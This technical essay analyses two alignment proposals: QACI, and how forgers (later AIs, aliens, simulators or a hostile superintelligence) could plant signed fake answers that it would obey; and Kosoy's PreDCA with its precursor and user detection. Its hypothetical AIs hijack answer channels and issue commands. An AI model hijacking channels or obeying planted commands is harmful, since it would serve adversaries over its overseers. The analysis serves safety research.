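Loc instead relies on keeping only the heaviest match for each decoder pair, which should be the earliest. Leake hopes the user's answers will then outweigh those of AIs that appear later.

As defined, the rule is weaker than that, because it compares only world-states in which one decoder finds one string. It does give the question some protection, since a decoder that reads the user's laptop finds the original question first and discards later copies. But a decoder that reads some other place never finds the original, so its earliest match is the forger's copy.

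The rule is even weaker for the answer, because QACI runs Loc separately on every answer the user might have given. A forged answer is a different string from the genuine one, so the rule never compares them, even if the same decoder finds both. Only the lower weight of later world-states counts against the forgery.

In the twelve-cell universe, a forger can easily make up for that. The user found the request 0000 at the first step and stored the signed answer 1001 in cells 5 to 8 at the second. Suppose that 0111 is also a properly signed answer, and that an AI writes it into cells 1 to 4 at the eighth step. The user's answer comes one step after the question, so its time weight is proportional to 1/4. The forgery comes seven steps after the question and gets 1/64, a sixteenth as much. But Leake and Persson's *Formalizing the QACI Alignment Formal-Goal* suggests a simplicity weight that falls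 by a factor of four with each extra bit of program length. If "the first four cells" takes two bits fewer to program than "cells 5 to 8", the two answers have equal weight overall. If it takes three bits fewer, the forgery has four times the weight of the genuine answer.

More generally, an answer planted r times as long after the question as the genuine one loses a factor of r², and a decoder that is k bits shorter gains a factor of 4^k. The two factors cancel when k is the base-2 logarithm of r, so each doubling of the delay requires a decoder one bit shorter. If the user answers after a week, a forgery planted after a year has about 1/2,700 of the time weight and needs a decoder 6 bits shorter. A decoder 20 bits shorter gains a factor of 2^40, about a trillion, which offsets a delay of about 20,000 years. These figures assume that the universal computer takes about as many steps for one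 year as for another, and that running times and SimilarPasts scores are equal.

Savings of that size are easy to imagine. Picking out the Sun from the roughly 100 billion stars in our galaxy takes about 37 bits, and the centre of the galaxy should be easier to specify. An AI would need at least 26,000 years to get there, but that delay adds only about 20 bits. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has written a real decoder whose length we could measure.

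The figures also assume that Loc keeps only the earliest match within each quantum branch and adds the branches together. But the printed formula also counts every later moment at which the string is still there. The weights of all the moments after a given delay add up to roughly one divided by that delay, so under that formula waiting a year reduces the forgery's total weight by a factor of only about 52.

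On a stricter reading, Loc keeps only the heaviest world-state across all branches. Random events keep splitting branches into lighter ones, so a late forgery would have almost no weight, and the same goes for anything the user wrote after a week. A contrived decoder could take the cells just after the question, whatever they held, and flip them into a signed answer. It would need a list of a few billion bits, but far more random events than that happen in a room in a week, so its answer would probably outweigh the user's. QACI therefore seems to need one of the readings that make forgery easier.

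The time weighting, which was meant to favour the original, penalises a complete set of fakes even less for being late. Loc searches for the first observation from the beginning of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago, so a copy made a million years from now loses less than a tenth of a percent of its time weight. Loc then dates the question from that copy, so a shorter gap between the two gives the question more weight. If the operators generate their question a day after the first observation, and the forger puts its copy of the question one second after its copy of the observation, the forger's question gets about 7.5 billion times as much time weight.

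### Does the shared information help?

The background information ξ, which all the searches share, makes it harder for an isolated fake to succeed. Leake added it to make QACI more likely to locate the question and the answer in similar ways. If ξ already contains directions to the user's laptop, the answer search does not have to pick out the Sun again, so an AI loses the advantage of planting an answer at the centre of the galaxy.

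The AI could write its answer into the user's laptop instead. Then ξ helps the forgery as much as the genuine answer, since both decoders need to specify only a date and a range of memory. The forger can choose the range with the shortest description, but the operators can do the same by having the user store the answer in the simplest available place. If they do, the forger can't shorten the description much further, and the discount for lateness penalizes the forgery. QACI looks fairly well defended against this attack, although the discount is small if the AI arrives soon after the user has finished.

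ξ penalises a mixture of a real question and a planted answer, but it does not favour a real set over a complete and consistent fake one, because Score sums over every possible ξ. One ξ describes the location of the user's laptop. Another describes the location of a site where the forger has put copies of the question and both observations, along with a machine for answering. The searches share information just as efficiently at the forger's site as at the laptop, and if the site is easier to describe, its ξ starts with more weight.

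In the dialogue, Leake rejects the idea of tying ξ to our world by letting it use the observations without counting them toward its complexity. Leake's reason is that decoders could then contain the observations as constants and would not need to find them in the world.

### A signature without a secret

The signature on each answer is a hash, a fixed-length string that a program computes from some text. Usually, any change to the text gives an unrelated hash. A function called ExpensiveHash computes the signature from the payload (the answer itself) followed by the counterfactual question. The hash and payload together must be as long as the question file. If the file has 2³³ bits (about a gigabyte), the 2³¹-bit hash takes up a quarter of that length.

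Leake and Persson do not specify the function, but they set three requirements:

- The AI must be unable to compute it, even with tricks that only a superintelligence would find, while people must be able to compute it outside the AI.
- It must take longer to compute than a correct decoder could afford to run.
- Different inputs should rarely give the same hash.

They suggest, as an example, a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones.

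The hash is so long that random bits will essentially never match it. But a decoder could read a short payload from almost anywhere and compute the hash itself, which would make signed answers appear all over the universe. The running-time requirement is meant to make such a decoder too slow to matter.

That requirement is hard to meet. A correct decoder starts with a description of the whole universe, finds one laptop in it, and returns everything else as the remainder. On an ordinary model of a computer, this probably takes at least as many steps as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. No classical computer on Earth could run a longer computation than that in a week. A quantum computer might be able to run one that would take the decoders longer, because the decoders are classical programs, and classical programs seem to need exponentially more time for some quantum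 computations. So the quantum hash may be the only kind that could work, although Leake and Persson offer it only as an example. Nobody has proved that a classical program couldn't compute it about as quickly.

Even a perfect hash would not stop a forger inside the counterfactual world. An ordinary digital signature requires a private key that only the signer has, but ExpensiveHash has no key. The forger writes the payload and can read the question from the file on the user's computer. In the opening round, anyone who has read the plan already knows the question, which is a fixed sentence asking for a good scoring of actions, padded with zeros. The counterfactual user must be able to compute the hash with equipment available that week, and a later AI in the same world can use the same equipment or build something better. The restriction to classical computers applies only to the AI that the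 operators confine, and they expect its single action to launch an unconfined successor. The printed definition of a future also makes the answer search cover branches where the file still holds noise, so AIs in the real world could sign forgeries for the opening round too.

Forgery would be harder if the user signed the answer with a private key and destroyed the key at the end of the week. An AI that arrived later would then have to break the cipher or reconstruct the key from physical traces. Leake once mentioned tying the answer to a randomly generated key, but the formula includes no such key. A key could not replace the compute-intensive hash, because a decoder could include a key of a few hundred bits in its code and use it to sign accidental answers.

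Leake and Persson hope to find a formal way to check that neither the decoders nor the AI computes the hash. Leake also suggests dropping it and requiring the decoders to be agents trying to locate the blob in the intended way. That would need a mathematical definition of an agent and of what it is trying to do.

### A hostile AI during the user's week

The last open problem listed at the end of Leake's dialogue is that somebody might launch a hostile superintelligence during the counterfactual week. One character replies that she hadn't thought of that and that it sounds bad.

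A commenter on the story version of the plan had already described such a case. Many rounds into the users' reflection, someone else in the simulated world builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. This AI realises it is in a simulation, breaks into the channel that carries the user's answer, and tells the real AI to make as many paperclips as possible.

None of the defences applies because the search works as its designers intended. It finds the answer on the right computer, in the right week, before the launch of the QACI AI. The hash is valid because the hostile AI computed it on the user's equipment. A better location function would find the same answer.

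The hostile AI may not need to exist in many branches of the counterfactual week. Leake has each later round take the highest-weighted answer that evaluates properly. Someone who thinks and types for several days will hardly ever produce exactly the same text in two branches, so each honest answer gets only a tiny share of the weight. But an AI can send the same string in every branch where it exists. Even if that is only one branch in a thousand, its message could outweigh every individual honest answer. The dialogue does not mention this effect, which follows from choosing answers by weight. Users could reduce it by agreeing on standard wordings. The opening call to QACI is less exposed because it adds together the weights of all answers that evaluate to the same scoring function.

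Long chains of rounds add to the danger. If each round had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a takeover, a chain of a million rounds would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one. But the rounds aren't independent, because each one replays the same week from the same starting point with a different file. Even a million rounds might be safe if nobody in the world was close to building a superintelligence that week, but a few might be too many if one laboratory was close. The users' own notes could also add to the risk, because people who have studied AI for the equivalent of thousands of weeks may end up writing down how to build a superintelligence.

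Leake admitted to the commenter that this could happen, and that one would have to hope it never did in any simulated week. Leake wondered whether a thousand copies of the user could check one another's work, but thought this probably wouldn't help, since the AI could hack the copies. A mechanical vote, taken before anyone reads the answers, would give the AI less opportunity to hack them. But a thousand honest users would all write different texts, so two hostile AIs that returned identical ones might win the vote. Voting is more promising when users choose from a short list, for example when they judge whether a proof is valid, than when they write out what an AI should value.

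The operators can also choose an earlier week, because the formula doesn't require it to come just before the launch. They could generate the question and store the file for years, so that the counterfactual weeks fall in a period when nobody could have built a hostile superintelligence within seven days. But the users would have to begin their reflection with only what people knew then.

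## Can aliens or simulators forge the whole scene that QACI looks for?

Choosing a safe week does not protect against adversaries who have never been near Earth. The commenter who described the paperclip AI also argued that, in a large enough multiverse, somebody like the user produces every stream of data that could identify the user, and aliens somewhere fake the whole scenario for each one. Leake was not confident that the plan could stop this either, and suggested that cryptography might tie the answer to a unique random key.

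The other users in this argument are harmless, because another branch of history with the same user and the same file only gives the search a second genuine answer. The danger comes from the aliens, who can build fake intervals just as a later AI could. If the search gives such a fake enough weight, the AI on Earth scores its actions by what the aliens want, even though they never visit Earth or learn whether the fake worked.

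### Why a gigabyte seems like enough

A long random file is very unlikely to be matched by coincidence. The number of possible files of 2³³ bits, or about a gigabyte, has 2.6 billion digits. Suppose a decoder could start reading at any of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, at any of 10^60 moments. It would have 10^140 starting points, and a random string of only 500 bits would probably match at none of them. Leake calls accidental matches "Boltzmann blobs", apparently after Boltzmann brains, which are hypothetical minds that form when matter falls into the right arrangement by chance.

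If history takes a single course, aliens who have never seen the file would have to guess it, and no civilisation could try 2^(2³³) strings one after another. Anything in such a universe that contains the string almost certainly got it from the user's computer.

### Forgery across quantum branches

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics undermines this defence. In the dialogue, Leake lists as an open problem whether many-worlds would let alien superintelligences forge any blob the operators could produce, and hopes that someone who knows more physics will find out. Neither Leake nor Persson answers the question. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses the weights in their formula and assumes that Loc, their location function, adds branches together.

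Suppose that quantum events supply the n bits of the question. History then splits into 2^n groups of branches with equal weight, one for each possible string, so the genuine file exists in only a 2^-n share of the branches. If a machine in another galaxy fills n bits of its own memory from quantum events, its memory also matches the question in a 2^-n share of the branches. The aliens don't have to know the string, because one machine with a random source produces a fake of every possible string in some branch.

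The twelve-cell universe shows this on a small scale. Suppose that at the first step, one random event fills the user's memory and a second fills cells 9 to 12. This gives 256 branches of equal weight. The user's memory holds 1011 in 16 of them and cells 9 to 12 hold it in 16, so a decoder for either place finds the string in a sixteenth of the branches. A longer string shrinks both shares by the same factor, so it doesn't favour the user. The random key that Leake suggested has the same weakness if the search has to recognise the key, because the aliens can also generate keys at random.

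With the length gone, other things decide the contest. Write H for the share of branches in which the operators exist and create their file, and A for the share in which the aliens run their machine. Let m be the number of strings the machine tries, and k the number of bits by which its decoder is shorter than the decoder for the user's laptop. If the timing is equal, then

forged weight ÷ genuine weight = (A ÷ H) × m × 4^k.

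The factor m applies to attempts the machine makes in sequence in the same memory, because a single decoder works for all of them. A machine that refills its memory a million times gains a factor of nearly a million, as long as the refills take little time compared with the age of the universe. Building a million machines side by side would hardly help, because each needs its own address and the simplicity weight falls by a factor of four for every bit of address.

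Even the gain from repeated attempts depends on Loc keeping only the earliest match in each branch. The printed formula also counts later matches, so a file left untouched for an hour collects as much weight as an hour of new attempts. The aliens collect more weight than the file only if they run their machine for longer than the file lasts.

H is a bigger problem for the operators than m. They exist only because human history took a particular course, which quantum events probably influenced. If 200 accidents led to them, each as likely to have gone the other way, H is 2^-200, or about 10^-60. The aliens don't need such a specific history, because any civilisation that wants to forge the file will do. So if the search looked for the question alone and such forgers exist, their forgeries would probably far outweigh the genuine file.

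The operators can't avoid this by giving up quantum randomness. If a program computed the file from a short seed instead, inserting a request would again be a miracle with no history behind it, and aliens could run the same program.

### What the observations add

Besides Loc's preference for early matches, the formula is protected by two observations, μ₁ and μ₂, which the operators produce before and after the question. Leake and Persson expect them to include a full explanation of QACI with its mathematics, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a copy of a language model. In the dialogue, μ₂ is mostly μ₁ with newer material. The formula looks for the question and μ₂ in the futures of the world-state where it found μ₁, so a forger has to produce all three files, with the question before μ₂.

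Adding more random data would achieve nothing, because its length would cancel out just as the question's does. Wikipedia helps because human history is far more likely than a random source to produce it. Suppose that μ₁ takes up 100 gigabytes and that someone with a perfect model of human history could compress it to 10. History then produces exactly this archive in a share of about 2^-(80 billion) of the branches, while random bits match it in a share of about 2^-(800 billion). Aliens who rely on a random source therefore fall behind by a factor of 2^(720 billion), which neither more attempts nor a simpler address can make up.

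H also no longer puts only the operators at a disadvantage, because anyone who wants to match μ₁ has to come up with the products of human history.

A better forger would draw its archives from a model of how civilisations develop. If that model needed just 1 percent more bits than the perfect model to encode μ₁, the forger would lose by a factor of 2^(800 million). Perhaps only a detailed simulation of the Earth and its people, with quantum events deciding what happens in it, could come close enough. Such a simulation would run through all the courses human history could have taken, one in each group of branches, including the course that produces μ₁. If the aliens let it run a little longer, it would also produce the question and μ₂ about as often as the real Earth does, and they would then only have to change the answer.

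With the observations included, a forger has to simulate an inhabited planet, whereas a random source and some memory would otherwise be enough. Many civilisations might manage the simpler forgery, but presumably far fewer could or would run the simulation. The formula gives the genuine scene no further advantage over a forger who can run it. The aliens can run one simulation after another and copy the results into whichever memory is easiest to describe, so m and k matter again. Nobody has estimated how many such simulations a universe like ours contains.

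The explanation of the plan in μ₁ even helps the forger. The fake machine has to write its answers in the right formal language and sign them with the right function, and distant aliens can't know in advance which ones the operators will choose. But a machine that can read whatever archive turns up in its memory can look them up in μ₁. Leaving the explanation out would make little difference against aliens who simulate the planet, because they can watch the operators choose.

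A forger gains an advantage from a short gap between μ₁ and the question. The operators could easily remove that advantage, since nothing seems to prevent them from generating their own question just as quickly.

### Simulators outside our universe

A simulator in another universe doesn't need to guess anything about human history either. It runs the program for our universe, or part of it, and the archive, the question and the user all appear in the simulation. It can then replace what the user writes. The AI learns from its observations what its world contains, and a faithful simulation contains the same things.

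The simulated scene's weight depends largely on disputed calculations in the malign-prior debate, which compare the simplicity of the simulators' universe with that of ours. Leake and Persson don't discuss how QACI changes these calculations. QACI's weight for starting states falls by a factor of about four for each extra bit, rather than the usual two, so the simpler universe gets a larger advantage.

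The second change comes from the time weight, which counts the steps of a universal computer, not years. Suppose the simulators live in a large universe and compute all of ours, so that the scene takes a trillion times as many steps to appear as it does in our universe. On the earliest-match reading, the forgery's weight falls by a factor of a trillion squared, or 10^24. The simulators' universe would need a starting state about 40 bits shorter than ours to make up for that.

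A small universe would have the opposite effect. Its inhabitants might evolve quickly and simulate only the Earth, with a fake sky around it. If the scene then appears after a trillion times fewer steps than in our universe, the same factor of 10^24 favours the forgery. In the dialogue, Leake chooses this weighting because an exponential one would give almost no weight to anything that takes a lot of computing.

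An AI in a simulation may have very little to influence, which seems to be a weakness for simulators. The formula can't exploit this weakness, because the user supplies scores for actions, and a forged scoring function counts even if the action changes nothing in the forger's world. Leake and Persson consider asking for a utility function over whole worlds instead. The AI might then notice that it can't steer much of the future in what they call "hijacked sims", and choose its action for its effects in worlds where more depends on it. This resembles Matolcsi's remedy for his Oracle, which was to weigh each possibility by what is at stake. Leake and Persson say it isn't clear how their proposal would work, or whether it would help much.

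They don't mention one good reason to doubt it, which is that the forger writes the utility function for the hijacked simulation. The forger can assign 1 to every history in which the simulated AI issues a certain command and 0 to all others. The function's value then depends entirely on the AI's action, even if the simulation ends a moment later. The real AI, unsure which world it is in, has a strong reason to issue that command on Earth. A shortage of things to steer would protect the AI only if the designers had some measure of stakes that the forger couldn't set, such as the amount of matter an action affects. But such a measure would already be part of a theory of what matters, which QACI was supposed to get from its user.

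### Ideas that never reached the formula

The mathematics of the search includes the observations, the condition on their order, and Loc's preference for early matches, which Leake and Persson meant as a protection against forged blobs. Several other proposals exist only as a few sentences each.

The most developed of them replaces a fixed archive with an observation that the AI fetches on demand. The AI would get a very large lookup table whose entries are empty until it asks for them. A program would then retrieve the requested information, for example from the internet, and store it, so that the same request always gives the same result. To the AI, the table would look like an unchanging mathematical object. The AI's observation would in effect be the entire internet, although it could only ever read a small part.

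Leake thinks this kind of observation might help stop alien AIs from using many-worlds to generate blobs by brute force, but doesn't explain how. Presumably a forger would have to satisfy any request the AI might make, not just reproduce one file. That would exclude aliens who had forged only the file, but a fixed archive of human history already excludes nearly all of those aliens. Aliens with a simulated Earth could look up each archive entry in their simulation.

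On-demand observations would also have a confined AI send requests to the outside world, but the plan requires that the AI affect the world only through its one final action. Entries that arrive after the launch lose the protection of being in the past, because a rival AI may already be editing web pages by then. The characters in the dialogue agree that security concerns probably rule the idea out, yet it still appears among the directions worth exploring. The formula also doesn't define how to search for such a table, since Loc looks for a string of fixed length.

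Under another proposal, the search would accept a question only if the AI's action or running code belongs to the same scene. Leake offers this as a possible answer to many-worlds forgery, but Leake and Persson also express doubt about it, which seems justified. If the search looks only for the action's text, a fake machine can write down a suitable command without running any AI. If it looks for the running program, the forger has to run that program as well. This could be hard for aliens with modest equipment, but aliens who can simulate the whole Earth would already have the AI's launch in their simulation.

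Leake suggests making the decoders agents that try to locate the blob in the intended way. In principle, this could protect against aliens better than any of the other ideas, because a decoder trying to find the human user would reject an alien machine even if every bit in its memory matched. But the decoder would need to know what makes a user the intended one, and QACI searches for a random string to avoid having to describe the user. Even with a good description, a decoder might accept the simulated user in a forged scene, who behaves exactly like the real one until the forger interferes.

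### Would uncertainty make the AI careful?

One reader of the story version, who became mostly convinced after long discussions with Leake that the plan is workable, put some hope in the AI's caution. The reader compared the question to an "intentional glitch token". A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that hardly ever occurred in its training text, so the model hasn't learned how to respond to it. An AI can't work out from general knowledge where in the world a random file is, so it has to explore. Because all the utility it can obtain depends on that file, the reader expected the AI to be extremely careful while it searched.

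Leake similarly argued to a sceptic in the same thread that even an AI which doesn't yet know its utility function can guess that the function penalises damage heavily, and so will avoid causing any.

Both arguments assume that a human wrote the answer. If the AI thinks it more likely that aliens did, it has much less reason to expect damage to the Earth to count as bad under its goal. Caution is also mainly useful to an agent that expects to learn more. By exploring, the AI could learn a lot about physics and how often civilisations arise, and so improve its estimate of how common forgers are. But it could never check that estimate directly, because it can't observe other branches or universes.

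The thread also contains the opposite worry, that the AI would do nothing forever because it could never be sure which configuration of the world raises its utility. Under the 2023 formula, the AI can't wait, because it takes one action and then halts. Any caution would have to be part of that action, most likely as instructions to the better AI that Leake expects it to launch.

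## How does PreDCA find the user in a described world?

Unlike QACI, PreDCA needs a mathematical way to recognise a person. Before the AI can look for its user in a world hypothesis, it has to work out which programs the universe runs and which of them are agents.

The tools PreDCA uses to find the user come from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Kosoy devised PreDCA the following year and described it in forum comments and a talk. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, she renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and still called it a hypothesized protocol.

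### Which programs does a universe run?

Most statistical reasoning expresses uncertainty with a single probability distribution. In infra-Bayesianism, the mathematics underneath Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a set of distributions, and an agent judges each plan by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but it knows nothing about the bits on odd days. If it wrongly assumes that the odd-day bits are fair coin flips, that can stop it from learning the even-day pattern. The agent can avoid this assumption by using a set that contains every possible distribution for the odd days. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, which no single probability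 expresses, Knightian uncertainty.

A world hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a set of joint distributions over physics and computation. The physical part covers possible histories of the universe, described in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as quantum fields or tennis balls. The computational part covers possible tables that list an output for every program. Only one table is mathematically correct, but no AI can calculate every entry, so a hypothesis may allow many. The hypothesis also links the tables to physics. For example, if a computer runs a program, histories in which the screen shows 1 go with tables in which the program outputs 1.

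The AI uses this link to tell which programs run. It supposes that a program outputs 0, then supposes that it outputs 1, and compares what the hypothesis implies about the physical world in each case. If the two cases share no possible history, the universe definitely runs the program. If they look exactly alike, the AI has no reason to think that it does. For cases in between, Kosoy and Appel prove that

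highest probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. As an invented example, suppose the AI has no idea what a program outputs, but its hypothesis gives a certain lamp a 90 percent chance of being on if the output is 1 and a 20 percent chance if it is 0. The distance is 0.7, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70 percent.

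The bridge transform does this for all programs at once. To each pair of a table and a physical history, it adds the set of tables that the physical facts leave open. If every table in this set gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. Formally, if someone replaces the tables according to any fixed rule and discards each case where the new table falls outside its set, the resulting distribution must still belong to the original hypothesis. In other words, the computational facts can change freely as long as the facts that physics records stay the same. This only works if the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. A single distribution would allow no replacements, and Kosoy says that nearly every program would then count as running.

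The transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more computations. In the original theory, an agent therefore cannot want a program not to run, because it plans for the worst case, in which the program runs anyway. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must rank seeing both at least as high as seeing only one, and must rank seeing neither last.

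This is a serious problem for a protocol that has to infer what people want, since most people think some experiences are worse than none. When a reader asked how the theory could describe such people, Kosoy replied that she didn't know and listed some speculative possibilities. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives new definitions that remove the restriction.

### How does the AI find itself?

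An AI that only predicts its own inputs needs a bridge rule that specifies which part of the universe supplies them. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the AI instead knows its source code, a program that takes past observations and actions and returns the next action.

Suppose the AI is checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a red room. It first assumes that its program, given the red room as input, raises the left hand, and then assumes that the program raises the right hand instead. If the hypothesis implies different physical worlds in the two cases, it describes a universe that runs the AI's program on that input, so it predicts the observation. The AI can reject a hypothesis in which the universe never runs its program on the inputs it has received.

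The hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the AI is, because the bridge transform finds the AI's program wherever it runs. This removes the simulators' advantage of a shorter bridge rule. Kosoy suggested to Filan that this advantage might be a hundred bits, which would multiply a simulation hypothesis's probability by 2^100. Simulators could still benefit from living in a simpler universe.

But they gain nothing by running more simulations, although they could in Wei Dai's comparison. Under this theory, the universe either runs the AI's program on a given input or doesn't, and the number of copies has no meaning. Kosoy defends this by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many copies there are when the servers are side by side, or when one server calculates every byte twice to guard against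 errors.

Some strange hypotheses also become less likely. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera. An input predictor may give significant weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the camera's pixels are black, because that condition is short to state in terms of pixels. Stating it in terms of physics would require a long description of that particular camera.

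### Who could have prevented the AI?

The bridge transform also finds other programs, which lets the AI look for the people and other agents responsible for its existence. Under a given hypothesis, an agent is a precursor of the AI if the agent could have followed some policy that would have prevented the AI's program from running. A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible series of events. Since the bridge transform can never establish that a program isn't running, the definition presumably means that, under that policy, the hypothesis would no longer guarantee that the AI's program runs.

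Most precursors had nothing to do with building the AI. Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA in 2022, mentions a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. The policy that would have stopped the AI doesn't have to be likely or in character.

The definition excludes everything the AI creates. The AI looks for precursors before assuming anything about its own policy, so the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that an agent whose existence depends on that policy ever runs. Kosoy notes that without this exclusion, the AI could build a new agent and make it the nominal user. PreDCA therefore doesn't need a rule about dates like the one Leake proposed for QACI, although a rival AI built earlier can still be a precursor.

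The definition has a problem when a hypothesis already implies that the AI was created. Suppose an engineer called Mira starts the AI, and the hypothesis makes this certain. The test depends on what would have happened if she hadn't. In infra-Bayesianism, supposing something means removing every possibility in which it is false. Here that removes every possibility, so the hypothesis gives no sensible answer about whether the AI runs. The definition therefore fails to detect Mira, even though she could have left the AI switched off.

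Kosoy gives some reasons why this might not matter. A hypothesis that fixes Mira's decision may be so long that it has little weight. If a hypothesis instead leaves her decision entirely open, the worst case is that the AI never exists. Nothing the AI does can improve on that, so the hypothesis has almost no influence on the AI's choices. Mira might also start the AI only because she predicts that it will behave in a certain way. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides what to put in a box by forecasting what the chooser will do. Infra-Bayesianism can handle such cases, and the precursor test then works.

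In case these reasons fail, she proposes that the AI also examine coarser hypotheses, which say less about the world and whose descriptions are not much longer. One of them might keep the laws of physics and the history of the laboratory but leave open whether Mira presses the button. Removing the possibilities in which Mira presses it then leaves those in which she doesn't, and in those the AI doesn't run. In a later version of the proposal, the AI takes every coarser version of the hypothesis in its simplicity prior, weights each by its simplicity, supposes that Mira acts differently, and rescales what is left.

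This repair needs another detail that Kosoy's sketch doesn't supply. The simplest coarser hypothesis is that anything may happen, so whatever anyone does, it doesn't guarantee that the AI runs. Nearly every agent would therefore pass the test unless it compares the AI's prospects when Mira acts as expected with its prospects when she doesn't. Kosoy lists possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about the protocol.

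### What does an agent want?

To recognise agents, the AI needs a measure that separates a person from a rock. Kosoy and Appel's measure, g, compares what an agent does with what randomly chosen policies would do:

g = −log₂(share of random policies that serve the goal at least as well as the agent's own).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. The measure depends on the goal, so the AI can also use it to infer the goal. Write K(U) for the length in bits of the shortest description of a utility function U. The AI gives U a weight proportional to

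2^(g − K(U)),

so it favours goals that are simple and that the agent serves unusually well. The highest value of g − K(U) also measures how much of an agent the program is. Many programs could have produced the same observed behaviour, and the AI chooses the one with the highest value.

Suppose a woman walks through ten corridors. Each has four doors, one of them lit, and she always takes the lit door. Only one of the 4^10 (about a million) possible routes does this well, so g is 20 bits for the goal of taking lit doors. If that goal takes 8 bits to describe, it scores 20 − 8 = 12. A utility function that rewards her exact route by door number also has a g of 20, but its description takes 23 bits, 2 for each of the ten doors and 3 for the rest, so it scores 20 − 23 = −3. The lit-door goal is therefore 2^15, or about 33,000, times as likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how the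 penalty for length prevents the AI from concluding that people want exactly whatever they happen to do.

The penalty works less well when people make mistakes. If the woman takes the lit door in only eight corridors, 436 of the million or so routes do at least as well, and g falls to about 11 bits. Another utility function might reward lit doors in those eight corridors and the doors she took in the other two. Its g is still 20 bits, but listing the two exceptions adds about 9 bits to its description. The two functions therefore score almost the same, so the measure barely distinguishes her mistakes from her preferences. Kosoy expected some ambiguity like this for imperfect agents and suggested that the AI could probably resolve it arbitrarily, or perhaps by a method that avoids risk.

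A commenter on a summary of the protocol pointed out a worse case, in which a utility function could contain a complete copy of someone's brain and reward only what that brain would do. Its description would be very long but fixed in length, while its g would grow with every decision. If a woman in the corridors takes the lit door 80 percent of the time, this function gains about one bit per corridor on the simple one. If her brain took a billion bits to describe, this function would overtake the simple one after roughly a billion choices, and the AI would conclude that she wanted to make all her mistakes.

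This objection assumes that the random policies are drawn uniformly. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing them from a simplicity prior instead, which seems to answer it. The probability of drawing the policy of acting like that brain is then roughly determined by the policy's description length, so its g can't be much larger than the length of the utility function that contains it.

The change has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel don't discuss. "Take the lit door" is also a short policy, so the woman in the corridors no longer looks like much of an agent. To stand out, an agent has to serve a simple goal through behaviour that is hard to describe, as a good chess player does. But a short program could play just as well by trying every possible line of play, so the comparison probably has to limit computing time. Kosoy mentions computing resources as further parameters of intelligence, but she hasn't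 worked out which values would suit people.

She also thinks the measure depends on more than outward behaviour. In her theory, an agent has access to a computer, and its policy covers the calculations it requests as well as its actions in the world. For a human, the part of the policy that covers calculations roughly corresponds to conscious thought. The agent as described exists only if the universe runs those calculations. This could help the AI distinguish two agents who act alike but think differently.

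Whatever the details, the AI serves the utility function of the person who existed before it. If the AI later changes that person's mind, the changed person does not count as a precursor.

### Who is closest to the AI?

In Kosoy's first version, the AI combined the utility functions of all the human precursors. She notes that these might include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some of their hominid relatives. The AI also used a rough classifier to sort precursors into humans, irrelevant agents such as animals, and malign agents. It discarded any hypothesis in which it found a malign agent. She later added a way to pick out the user alone, so the AI relies somewhat less on the classifier.

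The user reads what the AI writes and replies, so the test looks for the shortest loop from the AI to another agent and back. To find whom the AI affects, the test calculates what the mutual information between the AI's actions and another agent's observations would be if the AI acted at random for a while. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the AI displays ten random symbols from an alphabet of 16, someone who reads them all receives 40 bits, and someone who sees none of them receives zero.

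The AI's future causal cone is everything it affects after it starts. The past causal cone of a later time t is everything that can affect the AI by then. An agent in both cones has had time to observe the AI and influence it in return. Nearby agents enter the overlap when t is small, and distant ones only when t is large, if at all. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who enters the overlap at the smallest t.

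The path from the user back to the AI is harder to measure. The user can see every symbol on the screen, but the AI's sensors can't detect every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value that should leave only the user in the overlap, and choosing the agent who remains there when the required amount of mutual information is highest.

Suppose the AI starts at noon and shows Mira one symbol a second for ten seconds. She reads them and types a reply, which arrives within half a minute. Tomás, a fisherman on another continent, has never heard of the project. Natural selection produced both of them, and in this example the AI treats evolution as a program that decides which organisms reproduce. The example isn't Kosoy's, but her tests apply to it as follows.

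- Mira passes the precursor test, with the repair if necessary, because she could have left the AI switched off. She passes the agency test and the classifier recognises her as human. With t set to 30 seconds, the AI's symbols give her 40 bits and her typing reaches the AI, so she is the user.
- Tomás is also a precursor, since he could have flown to the laboratory and cut the cable. He is as much an agent as Mira and just as human. Only user detection excludes him, because nothing he sees in those 30 seconds depends on the symbols.
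- Evolution is a precursor too, because a different course of selection would have produced no engineers. It may even pass the agency test, since organisms copy themselves far better than random arrangements of matter would, and copying is a simple goal. The classifier should label it irrelevant. User detection excludes it as well, because half a minute of symbols doesn't affect which organisms reproduce.

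The AI is not a candidate, because a precursor has to be another agent. The choice of t matters most for Tomás. If t were a year and the AI became famous, he might read its words in a newspaper and write to it, which would put him in the overlap.

A virus scanner on the AI's computer would be harder to exclude. It could have deleted the AI's program, and it might read every symbol and respond within milliseconds, so it would enter the overlap before Mira. Only the agency test or the classifier can stop it from being identified as the user. User detection therefore can't replace the other tests, even when nobody is trying to deceive the AI.

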